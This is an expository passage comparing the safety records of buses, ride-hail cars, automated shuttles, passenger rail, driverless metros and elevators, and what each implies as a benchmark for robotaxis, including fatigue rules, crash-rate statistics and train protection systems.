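In the United States, drivers need a commercial license with a passenger endorsement to drive a vehicle built for 16 or more people, including the driver, and a further endorsement to drive a school bus. Applicants must pass a written test and a driving test in the kind of vehicle they intend to drive. The alcohol limit for commercial drivers is 0.04%, half the limit for ordinary motorists in nearly every state. Transit agencies that accept federal money must test drivers for drugs before hiring them. They must also test for drugs and alcohol at random, after serious accidents, and whenever a trained supervisor has reason to suspect drug or alcohol use.

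These rules exclude most of the drunk driving that Goodall objected to in the average motorist's record, though sobriety probably reduces deaths more than it reduces minor crashes.

The rules on fatigue are much weaker. Truck drivers, airline pilots, train crews and interstate coach drivers all work under federal limits on their hours. *Transit Worker Fatigue and Developing Fatigue Risk Management Programs Webinar* (Novak, Staes and Dellis, 2026) describes transit as the only major mode without such limits. In October 2023 the Federal Transit Administration published a notice, *Transit Worker Hours of Service and Fatigue Risk Management*, that proposed considering them, but it withdrew the notice in July 2025. Its safety bulletin *Transit Worker Fatigue* (April 2026) makes recommendations instead of setting limits.

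Some agencies set their own limits. The country has several thousand transit systems, and in response to a federal request in 2024, 129 agencies reported limits on hours and 41 reported a formal program for managing fatigue. The European Union limits coach drivers to nine hours of driving on most days and requires a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. It exempts regular services on routes of up to 50 kilometers, so city bus drivers' hours there depend largely on national rules.

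The lack of a limit has consequences. In December 2024, a Milwaukee bus hit two pedestrians and killed one. According to Novak and colleagues, the driver had worked four 14-hour shifts in a row and slept for six hours.

Measuring the effect of long hours across a whole workforce is difficult. *Safety Analysis of Transit Bus Collisions and Operator Hours of Service* (Colavito, Blassic and Sharifi, 2025) combined records from transit agencies in Washington, Philadelphia, Atlanta, Minneapolis–St. Paul and San Diego. The records included clock-in and clock-out times for about 15,750 drivers, 10 million shifts and 90 million hours of work from 2018 to 2023. The agencies' moving buses had 2,589 reportable collisions in that time, but the researchers could match only 1,496 of them to a driver's shift. They calculated collisions per hour worked for each hour of the shift and, separately, by how many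 days off the driver had just had.

Collisions were less frequent than average in the first hour, when drivers often do paperwork and inspect the bus. The rate climbed from the sixth hour to the twelfth, but the individual hours did not differ from the average by more than chance. Drivers coming back from three days off had a rate clearly above average. The agencies thought that some had tired themselves out over a long weekend, or that weaker drivers took long weekends more often.

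The study compared dozens of conditions with the average, using a test that wrongly flags one in twenty of those that don't differ from it, so a few of its significant results are probably due to chance. It also did not account for the time of day. The agencies agreed that the findings were too uncertain to act on. An earlier study at Metro Transit in Minneapolis, which Colavito and colleagues cite, found that regular overtime raised a driver's risk of collision, as did even one day out of practice.

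Official records rarely mention driver fatigue. From 2014 to 2025, the Federal Transit Administration found 116 bus incidents that involved a tired driver, 38% of them between 6 and 10 in the morning. Agencies reported more than 52,000 collisions between buses and other vehicles in fiscal 2016 to 2025, so fatigue was recorded in at most about 0.2% of incidents. Colavito and colleagues cite estimates that sleepiness plays a part in 15 to 30% of road crashes worldwide. Bus drivers may be more alert than motorists, but the size of the gap suggests that investigators seldom establish whether a driver was tired. A bus benchmark therefore includes an unknown amount of tired driving, just as the average for cars includes drunk driving.

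### How much professional driving is worth

To isolate the effect of professional driving, researchers would have to compare professional and ordinary drivers in similar vehicles on the same streets. Ride-hail services nearly meet the similar-vehicle condition, because their drivers use ordinary cars.

The best-known ride-hail study began when Cruise, a General Motors robotaxi subsidiary that has since closed, wanted a human crash rate for the parts of San Francisco where its driverless cars operated. National data could not provide one, partly because they include only crashes that police recorded. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute developed an estimate for slow, dense city driving and presented it in *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human driver benchmarks* (2023). According to Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*, the estimate came from a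 study of 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving, conducted with General Motors and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute.

Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, examined this estimate. The Michigan team followed 1,149 leased ride-hail cars and found 36.2 crashes per million miles. The Virginia Tech team followed 89 cars, including some of the same ones, and found 50.5 per million, based on 21 crashes. Statistically combining the two results gave a benchmark of one crash per 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million, which is higher than either team's own rate.

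A combined rate can correctly be higher than either of its parts, because each method of detection misses some crashes that the other catches. But Chen and Shladover note that the procedure may count a crash twice if two records of it fail to match. They also object that the researchers chose the higher of two available rates for crashes inside the city. Both problems would raise the estimated crash rate for human drivers, making Cruise look better by comparison.

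Chen and Shladover calculated their own crash rate for human drivers from reports that Uber filed with California's utilities regulator. Uber drivers had 2,158 crashes in 139 million miles of trips within San Francisco in 2020, or 15.5 per million miles. This rate is probably too low, since drivers do not always tell the company about minor crashes and the pandemic reduced traffic for much of that year.

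Whether Cruise appeared safer than human drivers depended on which of these rates was used. The company had announced 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles. Chen and Shladover counted 44 crashes in about 727,000 driverless miles, or 60 per million. That rate was slightly lower than the Michigan benchmark but almost four times that of Uber's drivers. However, the sample is small, and driverless car companies had to report every contact, however slight.

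None of this shows that driving for a living makes people drive better. Ride-hail drivers generally need only an ordinary license, and Chen and Shladover note that they are younger, more often male, and on the road for longer hours than other drivers, all of which raises their risk. The Michigan rate for ride-hail cars is about three times the 20.2 crashes per million miles that Goodall calculated for American drivers in general, but Goodall's figure covers all kinds of roads, while the ride-hail cars were driving in the middle of San Francisco.

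The record of bus drivers is no clearer. Goodall found that buses crashed more often than cars per mile and somewhat less often per hour. More recent figures from Edwards and Glendon show that buses collided with other vehicles 181 times per 100 million miles of service in fiscal 2016 and 203 times in fiscal 2025. Licensing and drug testing were not relaxed in that time, so they don't explain the rise. The five cities in the fatigue study had about 336 collisions per 100 million miles, even excluding collisions with stationary buses. The national rate, which includes small towns and dial-a-ride vans, is about 220 for collisions with vehicles and people together. Where a bus runs can evidently change its crash rate by half or more, so training would have to be very effective for its benefit to be noticeable.

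Dial-a-ride vans may be the closest professionally driven equivalent to robotaxis. Passengers book them by the trip, and each van usually carries one or two people. The National Academies' *Background on the U.S. Public Transit Sector and Its Safety Performance* gives casualties for 2014, counting passengers, workers and the public but not known suicides. Dial-a-ride had 9.8 deaths and 1,636 injuries per 100 million passenger trips, about six times the bus rates of 1.7 and 265.

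Dividing by hours in service reverses the result. The vans spent about 56 million hours in service in 2015 and buses about 161 million. Combined with casualties from 2014, those hours give 0.18 deaths and 30 injuries per million hours for the vans, against 0.54 deaths and 85 injuries for buses. A van did about a third as much harm per hour as a bus, but it carried so few people that the harm per passenger was much greater. Robotaxis are also likely to do less harm than buses per hour but more per passenger. The van death rate is based on only ten deaths, and many dial-a-ride passengers are old or disabled, so they are more easily hurt for reasons that have little to do with driving.

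### What the weight of a bus does

The National Academies attribute transit's good safety record partly to its highly trained operators. They also point out that buses are larger and more solidly built than cars, and travel more slowly.

Suppose that a 12-tonne bus and a 1.8-tonne car meet at a closing speed of 50 km/h and stay together after the impact. Momentum, which is mass times velocity, is the same in total before and after. It follows that each vehicle's speed changes by a share of the closing speed equal to the other vehicle's share of the combined mass:

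Bus: 1.8 / (12 + 1.8) × 50 ≈ 6.5 km/h

Car: 12 / (12 + 1.8) × 50 ≈ 43.5 km/h

The bus passengers feel a jolt like a bump at walking pace. The people in the car undergo a change in speed almost seven times as large, and the risk of death rises steeply with that change. If they had hit another 1.8-tonne car, each car would have changed speed by 25 km/h. The weight that protects the bus passengers therefore adds 18.5 km/h to the change in speed for the people in the car, and this calculation does not depend on either driver's skill.

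A robotaxi would not have this protection. If a 2.2-tonne robotaxi took the place of the bus, its speed would change by 22.5 km/h and the other car's by 27.5 km/h. The robotaxi's passengers would undergo more than three times the speed change that the bus passengers did, and the software might have had no way to prevent the collision.

A vehicle's weight matters much less to a pedestrian, because even a car is many times heavier than a person. If a bus traveling at 30 km/h hits an 80-kilogram person and carries them along, the person reaches 29.8 km/h, compared with 28.7 km/h for a car. The shape of the vehicle's front and what the driver can see probably matter more. Edwards and Glendon's 2025 figures suggest that 379 of the 689 people killed or injured in crosswalks at intersections were hit by buses turning left. The pillars and mirrors beside a bus driver can hide a pedestrian during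 that turn. A robotaxi's roof sensors do not have this blind spot, so avoiding such collisions should be a modest requirement.

Crash records are consistent with the arithmetic. From 2015 to 2024, people aboard school vehicles made up 11% of the dead in crashes involving school transport. But the National Safety Council finds that school bus passengers and drivers made up 43% of the injured. A bus carries many people, so one crash can bruise dozens of them, while the few people in a car that collides with it are most likely to die.

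The bus benchmark is therefore too strict on passenger deaths and too lenient on deaths outside the vehicle. Even a robotaxi that never made a mistake might have a higher passenger death rate than a bus, because other drivers would still run into it and it weighs about as much as their vehicles. Goodall found that buses killed twice as many people outside the vehicle per vehicle-mile as cars did, and some of that difference is due to the greater weight of buses. A car that drove exactly as well as a bus on the same streets should kill fewer people in other cars.

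### Automated buses and shuttles

Automated buses allow a closer comparison because the vehicle does the same job and only the driver changes. Most that have carried the public are small electric shuttles that hold about a dozen people and usually travel at less than 15 mph with an attendant aboard.

A self-driving shuttle built by the French company Navya was hit by a delivery truck in Las Vegas in November 2017, on its first day of public service. The shuttle had stopped for the truck, which was backing into an alley and kept reversing until it hit the shuttle. The National Transportation Safety Board held the truck driver mainly responsible, but added that the shuttle's attendant had not been in a position to take manual control in an emergency. A bus driver in the same situation would probably have sounded the horn or backed up.

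In February 2020, a shuttle from another French company, EasyMile, made an emergency stop at about 7 mph in Columbus, Ohio, and a passenger fell from her seat. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration then suspended passenger service on the company's shuttles in ten states. The shuttle had hit nothing, so a count based on police reports of crashes would miss the incident. Braking whenever the sensors detect an obstacle protects people outside the shuttle but puts passengers at some risk, particularly if they are standing or have no seat belt.

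From May 2023 to February 2025, the bus operator Stagecoach ran full-size automated single-deck buses in ordinary traffic at up to 50 mph, on a 14-mile route across the Forth Road Bridge to Edinburgh. A trained driver sat at the wheel throughout, ready to take over. The safety of such a service depends on both the driver and the software, and outsiders cannot easily tell which of them prevented a given crash.

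Evidence also accumulates slowly because the shuttles travel at low speed and the fleets are small. At the national rate of about 220 reportable collisions per 100 million miles, a shuttle service would need to cover about 1.4 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its collision rate is no higher than that of ordinary buses. A single shuttle averaging 10 mph for ten hours a day would take 37 years to travel that far.

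## Passenger rail: protected track and automatic trains

Buses and robotaxis have to cope with whatever is on the street. Railways keep most hazards off the track, and on many lines automatic equipment brakes the train if the driver fails to. Rail is the safest form of land transport for the people on board. Some lines have no drivers, and people who expect self-driving cars to become safe often cite them. Driverless trains have a good record, mostly because of the track and signals, which already protected passengers when trains had drivers.

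### Passenger deaths in Europe and the United States

From 2012 to 2021, 0.077 train passengers died per billion passenger-kilometers in the European Union, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Report on Railway Safety and Interoperability in the EU 2024* (2024). The agency puts the risk at about three times that level in buses and coaches and 30 times in cars, which implies rates of roughly 0.23 and 2.3. The International Railway Safety Council's older train rate, for 2019, is similar at 0.09. The ten-year EU train rate equals about 0.012 deaths per 100 million passenger-miles, a little over a third of Goodall's rate for American passenger rail.

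The comparison favors trains in two ways. The train figure counts only passengers, while the bus and car figures include drivers. The rates are also per kilometer, which favors faster vehicles. If a train averages twice the speed of a bus, its threefold advantage per kilometer becomes a 1.5-fold advantage per hour.

American figures come from two agencies, one for urban transit and one for mainline railroads. The National Academies give the following transit rates for 2014, which cover everyone except known suicides.

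| Service | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million trips | Injuries per 100 million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subway | 93 | 2.4 | 137 |
| Light rail | 39 | 8.1 | 190 |
| Commuter rail | 85 | 21.9 | 369 |
| Bus | 86 | 1.7 | 265 |

Subways had more deaths per trip than buses but about half as many injuries. Commuter trains look worst partly because their passengers travel much farther on each trip. Dividing deaths by distance instead of trips narrows the gap between rail and buses. The three kinds of rail had 217 deaths in 2014, and their passengers traveled 32.4 billion miles in 2015. That gives about 6.7 deaths per billion passenger-miles, compared with 4.6 for buses.

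Very few of these people were passengers. On mainline railroads, which include Amtrak and commuter lines, one train passenger died in 2025 and none in 2024. These Federal Railroad Administration counts appear in *Crashes in Thailand, Spain don't mean trains are unsafe*, published by the High Speed Rail Alliance, which campaigns for high-speed rail. The alliance quotes Allan Zarembski, a railroad engineer at the University of Delaware, who considers ten passenger deaths a bad year.

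### How one disaster changes a rate

So few passengers die on EU railways in an ordinary year that a single collision can account for most of a year's deaths. Sixteen passengers died in 2024, according to Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025). Passengers now travel about 444.5 billion kilometers a year on those railways (Kiprinform, *EU rail travel reached 8.7 billion trips and 444.5 billion passenger-kilometres*, 2026), so the 2024 rate was about 0.036 deaths per billion passenger-kilometers, half the ten-year average. In 2023, 54 passengers died, 49 of them in one collision at Tempi, Greece.

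On the night of February 28, 2023, a station master at Larissa sent a passenger train north on the wrong track, toward an oncoming freight train. That part of the line had no working automatic protection that could have stopped either train. The collision killed 57 people, 49 of whom Eurostat classes as passengers.

Rail travel in Greece amounts to only about 0.7 billion passenger-kilometers a year, so the Greek rate for 2023 was about 49 / 0.7 = 70 deaths per billion passenger-kilometers. That is some 30 times the European rate for people in cars. At the average European train rate, that much travel would produce one passenger death every 18 or 19 years, and 49 deaths in about 900 years. A single year's rate is not a useful estimate of the risk to Greek passengers, whether it is 70 in the year of a disaster or zero in a quiet year. The condition of the signals and the number of near misses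 are better evidence. The railway agency therefore also collects counts of warning events, such as trains passing a red signal.

Larger countries have the same problem to a lesser degree. In 2013 a Spanish express took a curve at Santiago de Compostela at more than twice the permitted speed, according to The Independent's *Spain train crash*, and 79 people died. They made up 81% of passengers killed on EU railways that year, and Spain still had one of Europe's highest passenger death rates over 2012 to 2022 as a whole.

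Spain had two more disasters in 2026. On January 18, two high-speed trains collided at Adamuz, in Andalusia. Diari Catalunya's *Sánchez defends rail safety following Adamuz and Gelida accidents* reports a total of 47 deaths from that collision and a smaller accident at Gelida, near Barcelona, where one person died. On October 28, another collision at Urda, south of Madrid, killed at least 69. If nearly all of these roughly 115 people were passengers, and no other passenger dies on a European train this year, the EU rate for 2026 will be about 0.26 deaths per billion passenger-kilometers, slightly higher than the usual rate for buses. Averaged over ten years, these deaths add about 0.026 to the rate.

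In a Polskie Radio article, Andrew Evans of Imperial College London, who built the database of European train accidents that the railway agency uses, describes the distribution of deaths per accident as asymmetrical, with most fatal accidents killing few people and some killing many. Robotaxi crashes should normally kill one or two people at a time, so a robotaxi death rate should stabilize after fewer deaths than a railway's. The exception would be a software fault that caused many vehicles to crash in the same week.

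### Who dies on the railways

In 2024, 750 people died in railway accidents in the EU. Two-thirds of them (492) were on the tracks without permission, and another 191 were using level crossings, where a road crosses the line. Passengers accounted for 2%. Nearly 30 railway workers die each year, more than the number of passengers in most years. The director of the European Union Agency for Railways calls for action on these workers' deaths in the agency's *Progress on safety and interoperability* (2026).

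Suicides are additional to the 750. There were 2,357 of them on EU railways in 2024, more than three times the number of accident victims. The total number of deaths therefore depends heavily on a counting rule:

Passengers only: 16 / 444.5 ≈ 0.04 deaths per billion passenger-kilometers

All accident victims: 750 / 444.5 ≈ 1.7

All victims and suicides: 3,107 / 444.5 ≈ 7.0

The second and third figures overstate the danger of passenger trains, since freight trains hit some of these people. Even so, rail's safety advantage over cars shrinks from 30-fold for people on board to a modest one when the count includes all accidental deaths. When suicides are also included, rail looks several times more dangerous than cars.

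Leaving suicides out makes the comparison with road vehicles fairer, because American road statistics also omit deaths that officials rule suicides. But it can be hard to tell a suicide from an accident, for example when a person dies on the track with no witness and no note, and countries draw the line differently. The railway agency also warns against crediting railways with the fall in suicides and trespasser deaths, because suicide in general fell by a similar amount over the same years.

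The American pattern is much the same. Of the 581 people who died in railroad incidents in 2025, 560 were trespassers and 247 died at crossings. At least 226 people must be in both categories, presumably because a driver who goes around a lowered gate counts as a trespasser. In urban rail, according to federal figures in the National Academies' report, 77% of the dead were neither riders nor employees, and 81% of that group, or about 62% of all deaths, were trespassers or suicides.

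Countries differ widely in how often their trains kill people outside the train. The Australian rail regulator, ONRSR, compared average deaths per million train-kilometers, excluding suicides. The rate was 0.925 in the United States, 0.521 in Canada, 0.078 in Australia and 0.069 in Switzerland. Great Britain had the lowest rate, which was 0.032 in its best recent year. The American rate was more than ten times the Australian or Swiss rate. American railroads carry mostly freight, over long lines that are easy to walk onto and have many crossings. Fences and bridges probably affect these rates more than anything the driver does.

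### How railways keep trains apart

Trains need more protection from collision than cars do because steel wheels grip steel rails poorly. A vehicle moving at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*² / 2*a*. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 meters per second squared stops in about 14 meters. A train might manage 1 meter per second squared in an emergency, so it would need about 140 meters to stop from 60 km/h and more than 1.5 kilometers from 200 km/h. A train driver often cannot see far enough to stop in time and cannot steer around anything, so railways need other ways to keep the track ahead clear.

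Passenger railways begin by keeping other traffic off the track. On a subway or high-speed line, tunnels, viaducts or fences exclude nearly everyone, and the remaining problem is keeping trains away from each other.

Signaling engineers solve that problem by dividing the line into block sections and admitting only one train to each at a time. Traditionally, a track circuit detects the train. A weak electric current runs through the two rails of a section and holds a relay closed. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the rails, so the current bypasses the relay, the relay opens, and the signal behind the train turns red. A broken rail, a cut wire or a power failure also opens the relay, so most faults stop traffic rather than let a train through. Many newer metros use radio instead. Each train continually reports its position, and a computer works out how close the next train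 may come.

Trains also change tracks, at movable rails called points. An interlocking, once a frame of mechanical levers and now usually a computer, keeps a signal at stop until the points ahead are locked in place and no conflicting route is open. If a signaler tries to send two trains onto the same stretch of track, the interlocking blocks the command.

None of this helps if a driver ignores the signal. Automatic train protection deals with that case. The equipment on the train receives the distance *d* to the point where it must stop, and calculates the highest speed from which it still can:

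*v* = √(2*ad*)

If a train has 500 meters left to stop and brakes at 0.7 meters per second squared, its speed limit is 26.5 meters per second, or about 95 km/h. If the train goes faster, the equipment applies the brakes. Simpler versions act only at particular points along the line. The United States required this kind of protection on its main passenger lines after a commuter train driver who had been sending text messages ran a red signal at Chatsworth, California, in 2008 and hit a freight train, killing 25 people.

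European lines vary widely in how much of this equipment they have. The railway agency considers this one of the main reasons some member states are much safer than others. However, richer countries also tend to have better track and maintenance, and the agency does not separate the effects.

The collision at Urda happened after the automatic protection system, LZB, failed at 8:31 in the morning. LZB continuously sends instructions to the driver's cab. At 8:53 a train of the state operator Renfe, traveling at between 160 and 200 km/h, hit a train of its competitor Iryo that had stopped and could not restart (Arqué Nueno (2026), in *El primer informe de l'accident a Toledo diu que l'AVE anava entre*). Renfe confirmed that its train had permission to proceed after the failure (González (2026), in *Double failure revealed in Toledo train disaster*). Euronews' *Primer informe de Urda* (2026)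 puts the distance without protection at 63 kilometers, although the investigators did not state how far the Renfe train had traveled before the impact. At 160 to 200 km/h, its driver would have needed between one and one and a half kilometers to stop.

Spanish authorities blamed both a computer failure and apparent human error (Kent (2026), in *What caused the deadly train crash in Spain*), and ABC News' *Spain's latest deadly train crash puts human error and systemic failure under* (2026) describes a public dispute over which was responsible. The investigators' first report describes a chain of faults, instructions and actions, and leaves every hypothesis open, according to Rivero, Gómez and Arráez (2026), in *Informe preliminar de la tragedia de Urda*. The two explanations are compatible, because human error should eventually be expected when a procedure lets trains keep running fast with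 only one human check to prevent a collision. In 2025 Spain's rail accident investigators had warned that a visual check was the "only barrier" against a collision of this kind, as Diario de Navarra's *Expertos ferroviarios avisaron del riesgo de choque por fallo humano* (2026) reported.

Working signals cannot prevent every kind of collision. At Adamuz, one train derailed and collided with another. Investigators provisionally attribute the accident to a broken rail joint on a straight, recently refurbished section of track (Florence School of Regulation's *Train crashes in Spain*). At Eschede in Germany in 1998, part of a wheel broke off through metal fatigue, causing a derailment that killed 101 people. Maintenance, good-quality steel and regular inspection protect against accidents like these.

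### When stopping is safe

All the equipment in the previous steps responds to a fault by stopping the train. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition that a machine can enter after a fault without creating a new danger. A stationary train is usually in a safe state, because the signals behind it hold back the next train. Engineers can therefore design a track circuit, brake or computer to stop the train whenever the part fails, without having to predict how it will fail.

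A stopped train can still be in danger. In January 2015 a Washington subway train stopped in a tunnel near L'Enfant Plaza station because of electrical arcing from the power supply. Smoke filled the tunnel, killing one passenger and injuring 92 people. The stationary train at Urda was in danger because the system that should have protected it from behind had failed.

Stopping is unsafe much more often for a robotaxi than for a train. During San Francisco's power outage in December 2025, Waymo vehicles stopped at intersections, as a train would have. But nothing holds back the traffic behind a stationary car, and a fire engine cannot get past a blocked junction. The usual alternative, pulling over to the curb, can be worse. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then drove 20 feet to the curb with her pinned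 underneath. Zipper notes that a human driver would probably have stayed put.

An automated driving system therefore has to choose its response to a fault according to the circumstances, using the same sensors and software that may have caused the fault. It may also need help from remote staff. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, has suggested that Waymo's remote assistance staff may have contributed to the stoppages during the power failure. Railways have control-room staff too, but the train is already stationary and protected while they decide what to do.

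### Grades of automation

Railway engineers rank automatic trains on a scale from 0 to 4, known as the grades of automation.

| Grade | Who or what runs the train | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A driver, by sight, with no automatic protection | Streetcars in traffic |
| 1 | A driver, with automatic train protection | Many main lines |
| 2 | Equipment starts and stops the train; a driver in the cab works the doors and takes over after a fault | Washington subway in 2009 |
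| 3 | Equipment drives; an attendant on board works the doors and handles emergencies | Docklands Light Railway, London |
| 4 | Equipment does everything, with no staff needed on board | Lille metro, Paris Line 14 |

A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel resembles a train at grade 4, and a car whose driver must watch the software and be ready to intervene resembles one at grade 2. The scale measures how many of the crew's tasks are automated, not how safe the train is. The step to grade 1 matters most for preventing collisions, because a train at that grade already brakes by itself when its driver misses a red signal. Going from there to grade 4 mainly lets an operator run more trains with fewer staff. It also brings some safety gains, since a computer does not fall asleep, but it removes a person who might see someone on the track.

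Operators of driverless lines use other safeguards in place of a driver watching the track. The most common is a wall of platform doors that open only when a train has stopped behind them. Other lines, as in Nuremberg and Vancouver, use sensors that detect anything on the track and stop the trains.

### Driverless lines and staffed lines

Accident records can hardly show whether driverless metros are safer than similar metros with drivers, because driverless lines also tend to be newer, have platform doors, and run entirely in tunnels or on viaducts, with no level crossings. Simply comparing driverless and staffed lines would therefore make removing the driver look safer than it is.

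Lines converted from drivers to automatic trains come closer to a fair test of automation. Paris converted Line 1, its oldest metro line, in 2011 and 2012. The track, stations and passengers stayed the same, but the operator also installed platform doors and bought new trains, so any change in accidents afterward could be due to the automation, the doors or the trains.

The effect of platform doors is easier to isolate, since many cities have added them to lines that kept their drivers. Researchers who compared stations in Hong Kong, Seoul and Japan before and after barriers went up found that suicides on the track fell by well over half. Since people on the track account for most deaths on urban railways, a driverless line with platform doors should have a much lower death rate than an older staffed line without them, even if automatic control does not improve safety.

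Doors can also trap passengers. The *Annual Report for 2025* of Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) says that most of the platform accidents RAIB used to investigate involved passengers trapped in train doors and dragged. In 2025 it investigated only one such accident, and two in which people fell onto the track. In January 2022 a passenger on Shanghai's driverless Line 15 died after being caught in the platform doors.

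Passenger deaths are too rare to show whether driverless trains and ordinary trains differ in passenger risk. At the European rate of 0.077 deaths per billion passenger-kilometers, a driverless line would have to carry its passengers about 39 billion kilometers without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no more dangerous than an ordinary train. A busy line with 500,000 trips a day of five kilometers each would need about 43 years to reach that distance. The distance actually required is greater, because a single accident can kill several passengers.

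Removing drivers from protected lines does not seem to have made them noticeably more dangerous, but there seems to be no good evidence that it made them safer. That is enough for most railway regulators, who generally ask that new systems be at least as safe as existing ones.

### Accidents on automatic lines

The accidents that automatic lines have had are more informative than their death rates, because investigators worked out what went wrong.

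On June 22, 2009, a Washington subway train hit the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the moving train's operator, and injuring 52. The moving train was at grade 2, under automatic control with an operator in the cab. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a track circuit had failed to detect the stationary train. Faulty electronics produced a stray signal that closely resembled the normal one, so the relay behaved as if the section were empty and the equipment signaled the second train to keep going. The operator braked when she saw the train ahead, but too late to avoid the collision.

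Automatic control failed here in the way that track circuits are supposed to prevent. The failure was also organizational, because the transit authority had discovered the same type of fault after two near-collisions in 2005 and devised a test to find it, but its maintenance staff were not using the test routinely. Afterward the authority ran its trains manually for most of the next fifteen years.

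On October 5, 1993, a driverless train on Osaka's New Tram line did not stop at the Suminoekoen terminus and hit the buffers at the end of the track. About 200 people were hurt. The automatic control failed, probably because of a faulty relay that should have passed on the command to brake, and there were no staff on board to pull an emergency brake.

On June 1, 2019, a driverless train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line set off backward from the Shin-Sugita terminus and ran about 25 meters into the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. The Japan Transport Safety Board traced the accident to a break in the wire that carried the direction command to the motors. The motors stayed set for the old direction, but the rest of the control system received confirmation of the change and released the train. Automatic control had failed again, this time because the confirmation, by design, did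 not come from the motors. A driver would have noticed within a second or two that the train was going the wrong way.

Human drivers also hit buffers. In March 2014 a Chicago subway driver fell asleep, and the train ran past the end of the track at O'Hare airport and up an escalator, injuring 24 people.

On May 24, 2021, two trains collided head-on in a tunnel on Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line, injuring more than 200 people. One was driverless and full of passengers. The other was empty, and an employee was driving it manually after a fault. He set off in the wrong direction, and the control center did not catch the mistake. The passenger train's automatic control worked normally. The failures were in the manual driving and the handover between the two modes, which left the empty train without the automatic protection that would have kept it away from other trains.

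The Urda accident probably belongs with the one in Kuala Lumpur, because it happened after the train protection broke down and operation fell back to ordinary driving. Both lines had sophisticated equipment, but it had stopped working and staff were using procedures they seldom needed. A railway that measures its safety only in normal operation will miss this risk.

### From driverless trains to driverless cars

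Trains already run safely without drivers, but most of what makes them safe is not available to cars. The safety of driverless trains is therefore not enough to support the popular argument that cars can run safely without drivers too.

Exclusive track is the largest safety advantage of trains that self-driving cars lack. American transit gives a rough idea of how much it matters. Subways and light rail both use steel wheels, professional drivers and similar equipment, but subways have their own tunnels and viaducts while light rail often runs along or across streets. In 2014, light rail had 8.1 deaths per 100 million trips and subways had 2.4. Streets can't explain the whole gap, because subways also have better signaling. In Europe, accidents at crossings and those involving people on the track accounted for 98% of all deaths in railway accidents in 2024. Robotaxis face similar hazards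 on every trip because they share the road with cross traffic and pedestrians.

Train control is also simple enough to verify mathematically, because the computer uses little more than the train's position, its speed and the distance to the next obstacle. For Paris Line 14, which opened without drivers in 1998, engineers wrote the safety software in a formal language and proved that it met its specification. Nobody can specify a city street as completely. An automated driving system has to estimate what is around it from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and its makers can test those estimates but cannot prove them correct.

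Robotaxi companies borrow one part of the railway's method by limiting where and how their vehicles drive. Waymo's vehicles have mostly kept to city streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, in areas the company has chosen and mapped. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's transportation technology center, told Zipper that this makes it unfair to compare their record with that of human drivers, who also use highways. He is right about the comparison, but these limits follow the same strategy that made trains safe, and a city could take it further by giving robotaxis their own lanes or streets. The system would then become more like a metro, with a metro's costs and fixed routes.

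## Elevators: driverless machines in closed shafts

An elevator protects people much as a metro does, but more completely. Its car can only go up and down, a closed shaft keeps nearly everyone out of its way, and few buildings still employ anyone to operate it. According to Axios' *Why America is stuck with an elevator crisis* (2025), the United States has about a million elevators, which makes them by far its most common driverless vehicles. They are very safe to ride, but the exact risk is uncertain because the best death counts are about twenty years old and the industry's estimates of the number of trips differ roughly tenfold.

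### Deaths and injuries

Most American accounts of elevator safety go back to McCann and Zaleski (2006), *Deaths and Injuries Involving Elevators and Escalators*, a study from a research center run by the construction unions. They estimated that elevators and escalators together cause about 30 deaths and 17,000 serious injuries a year. They took deaths at work from a federal census for 1992 to 2003 and other deaths from consumer safety records for 1997 to May 2006.

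Elevators alone killed about 26 people a year. Fourteen were installing, repairing or cleaning elevators, or working beside open shafts. The other 12 were passengers, half of them riding as part of their jobs. The true number of passenger deaths may be somewhat higher, since the consumer records held cases from only 21 states and the District of Columbia. *Elevator accident statistics* (2024), a page by the law firm Miller & Hine, lists 91 deaths of people who were not at work from 1997 to 2010. That is 6.5 a year, close to the six passengers a year who were not working in the earlier data, so the rate hardly changed in the later years.

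The figure of 17,000 injuries is older than the figure for deaths. It comes from a Consumer Product Safety Commission estimate for 1994, based on a sample of 90 hospitals, which attributed 9,800 injuries to elevators and 7,300 to escalators. The Washington Department of Labor and Industries' *Final Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2021) gives newer rates from the commission's hospital data. In 2019 hospitals treated 4.26 elevator injuries and 3.68 escalator injuries per 100,000 Americans, or about 14,000 and 12,000 people. The number of elevators grew at least as fast as the number of injuries, so the rate stayed at about 14 or 15 injuries a year per 1,000 elevators. Calling most of these injuries "serious" overstates them, since hospitals sent 88% of the patients home without admitting them from 2014 to 2019.

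Later counts of worker deaths look worse, but they cover more than elevators. Dong, Wang and Katz (2018), in *Deaths and Injuries Involving Elevators or Escalators*, found that elevator-related deaths among construction workers rose from 14 in 2003 to 28 in 2016 and totaled 145 from 2011 to 2016. Their category includes hoists, aerial lifts and personnel platforms, which explains why 9% of the deaths were roadway incidents. The government also changed its classification in 2011. The Washington department's average of 48 worker deaths a year for 2011 to 2019 is equally broad, so it does not show that elevators have become more dangerous since McCann and Zaleski's count.

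China had 11.53 million elevators at the end of 2024, more than ten times as many as the United States, according to a national notice in *工作简报* (2025), the bulletin of 上海交通大学中国质量发展研究院, an institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In the mid-2010s, when about five million machines were registered, including escalators, Chinese regulators reported about 40 deaths a year. That is eight per million machines, compared with roughly 40 per million in McCann and Zaleski's American figures. Counting rules probably explain part of the gap, because the American total includes construction workers who fell into unfinished shafts, which had no registered elevator. Chinese elevators are also newer on average. Henan province's register grew by 6.7% in 2025, to 702,026, according to the provincial regulator's annual notice, 河南省市场监督管理局's *关于2025年全省特种设备安全状况的通告* (2026).

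### Rates per trip, mile and hour

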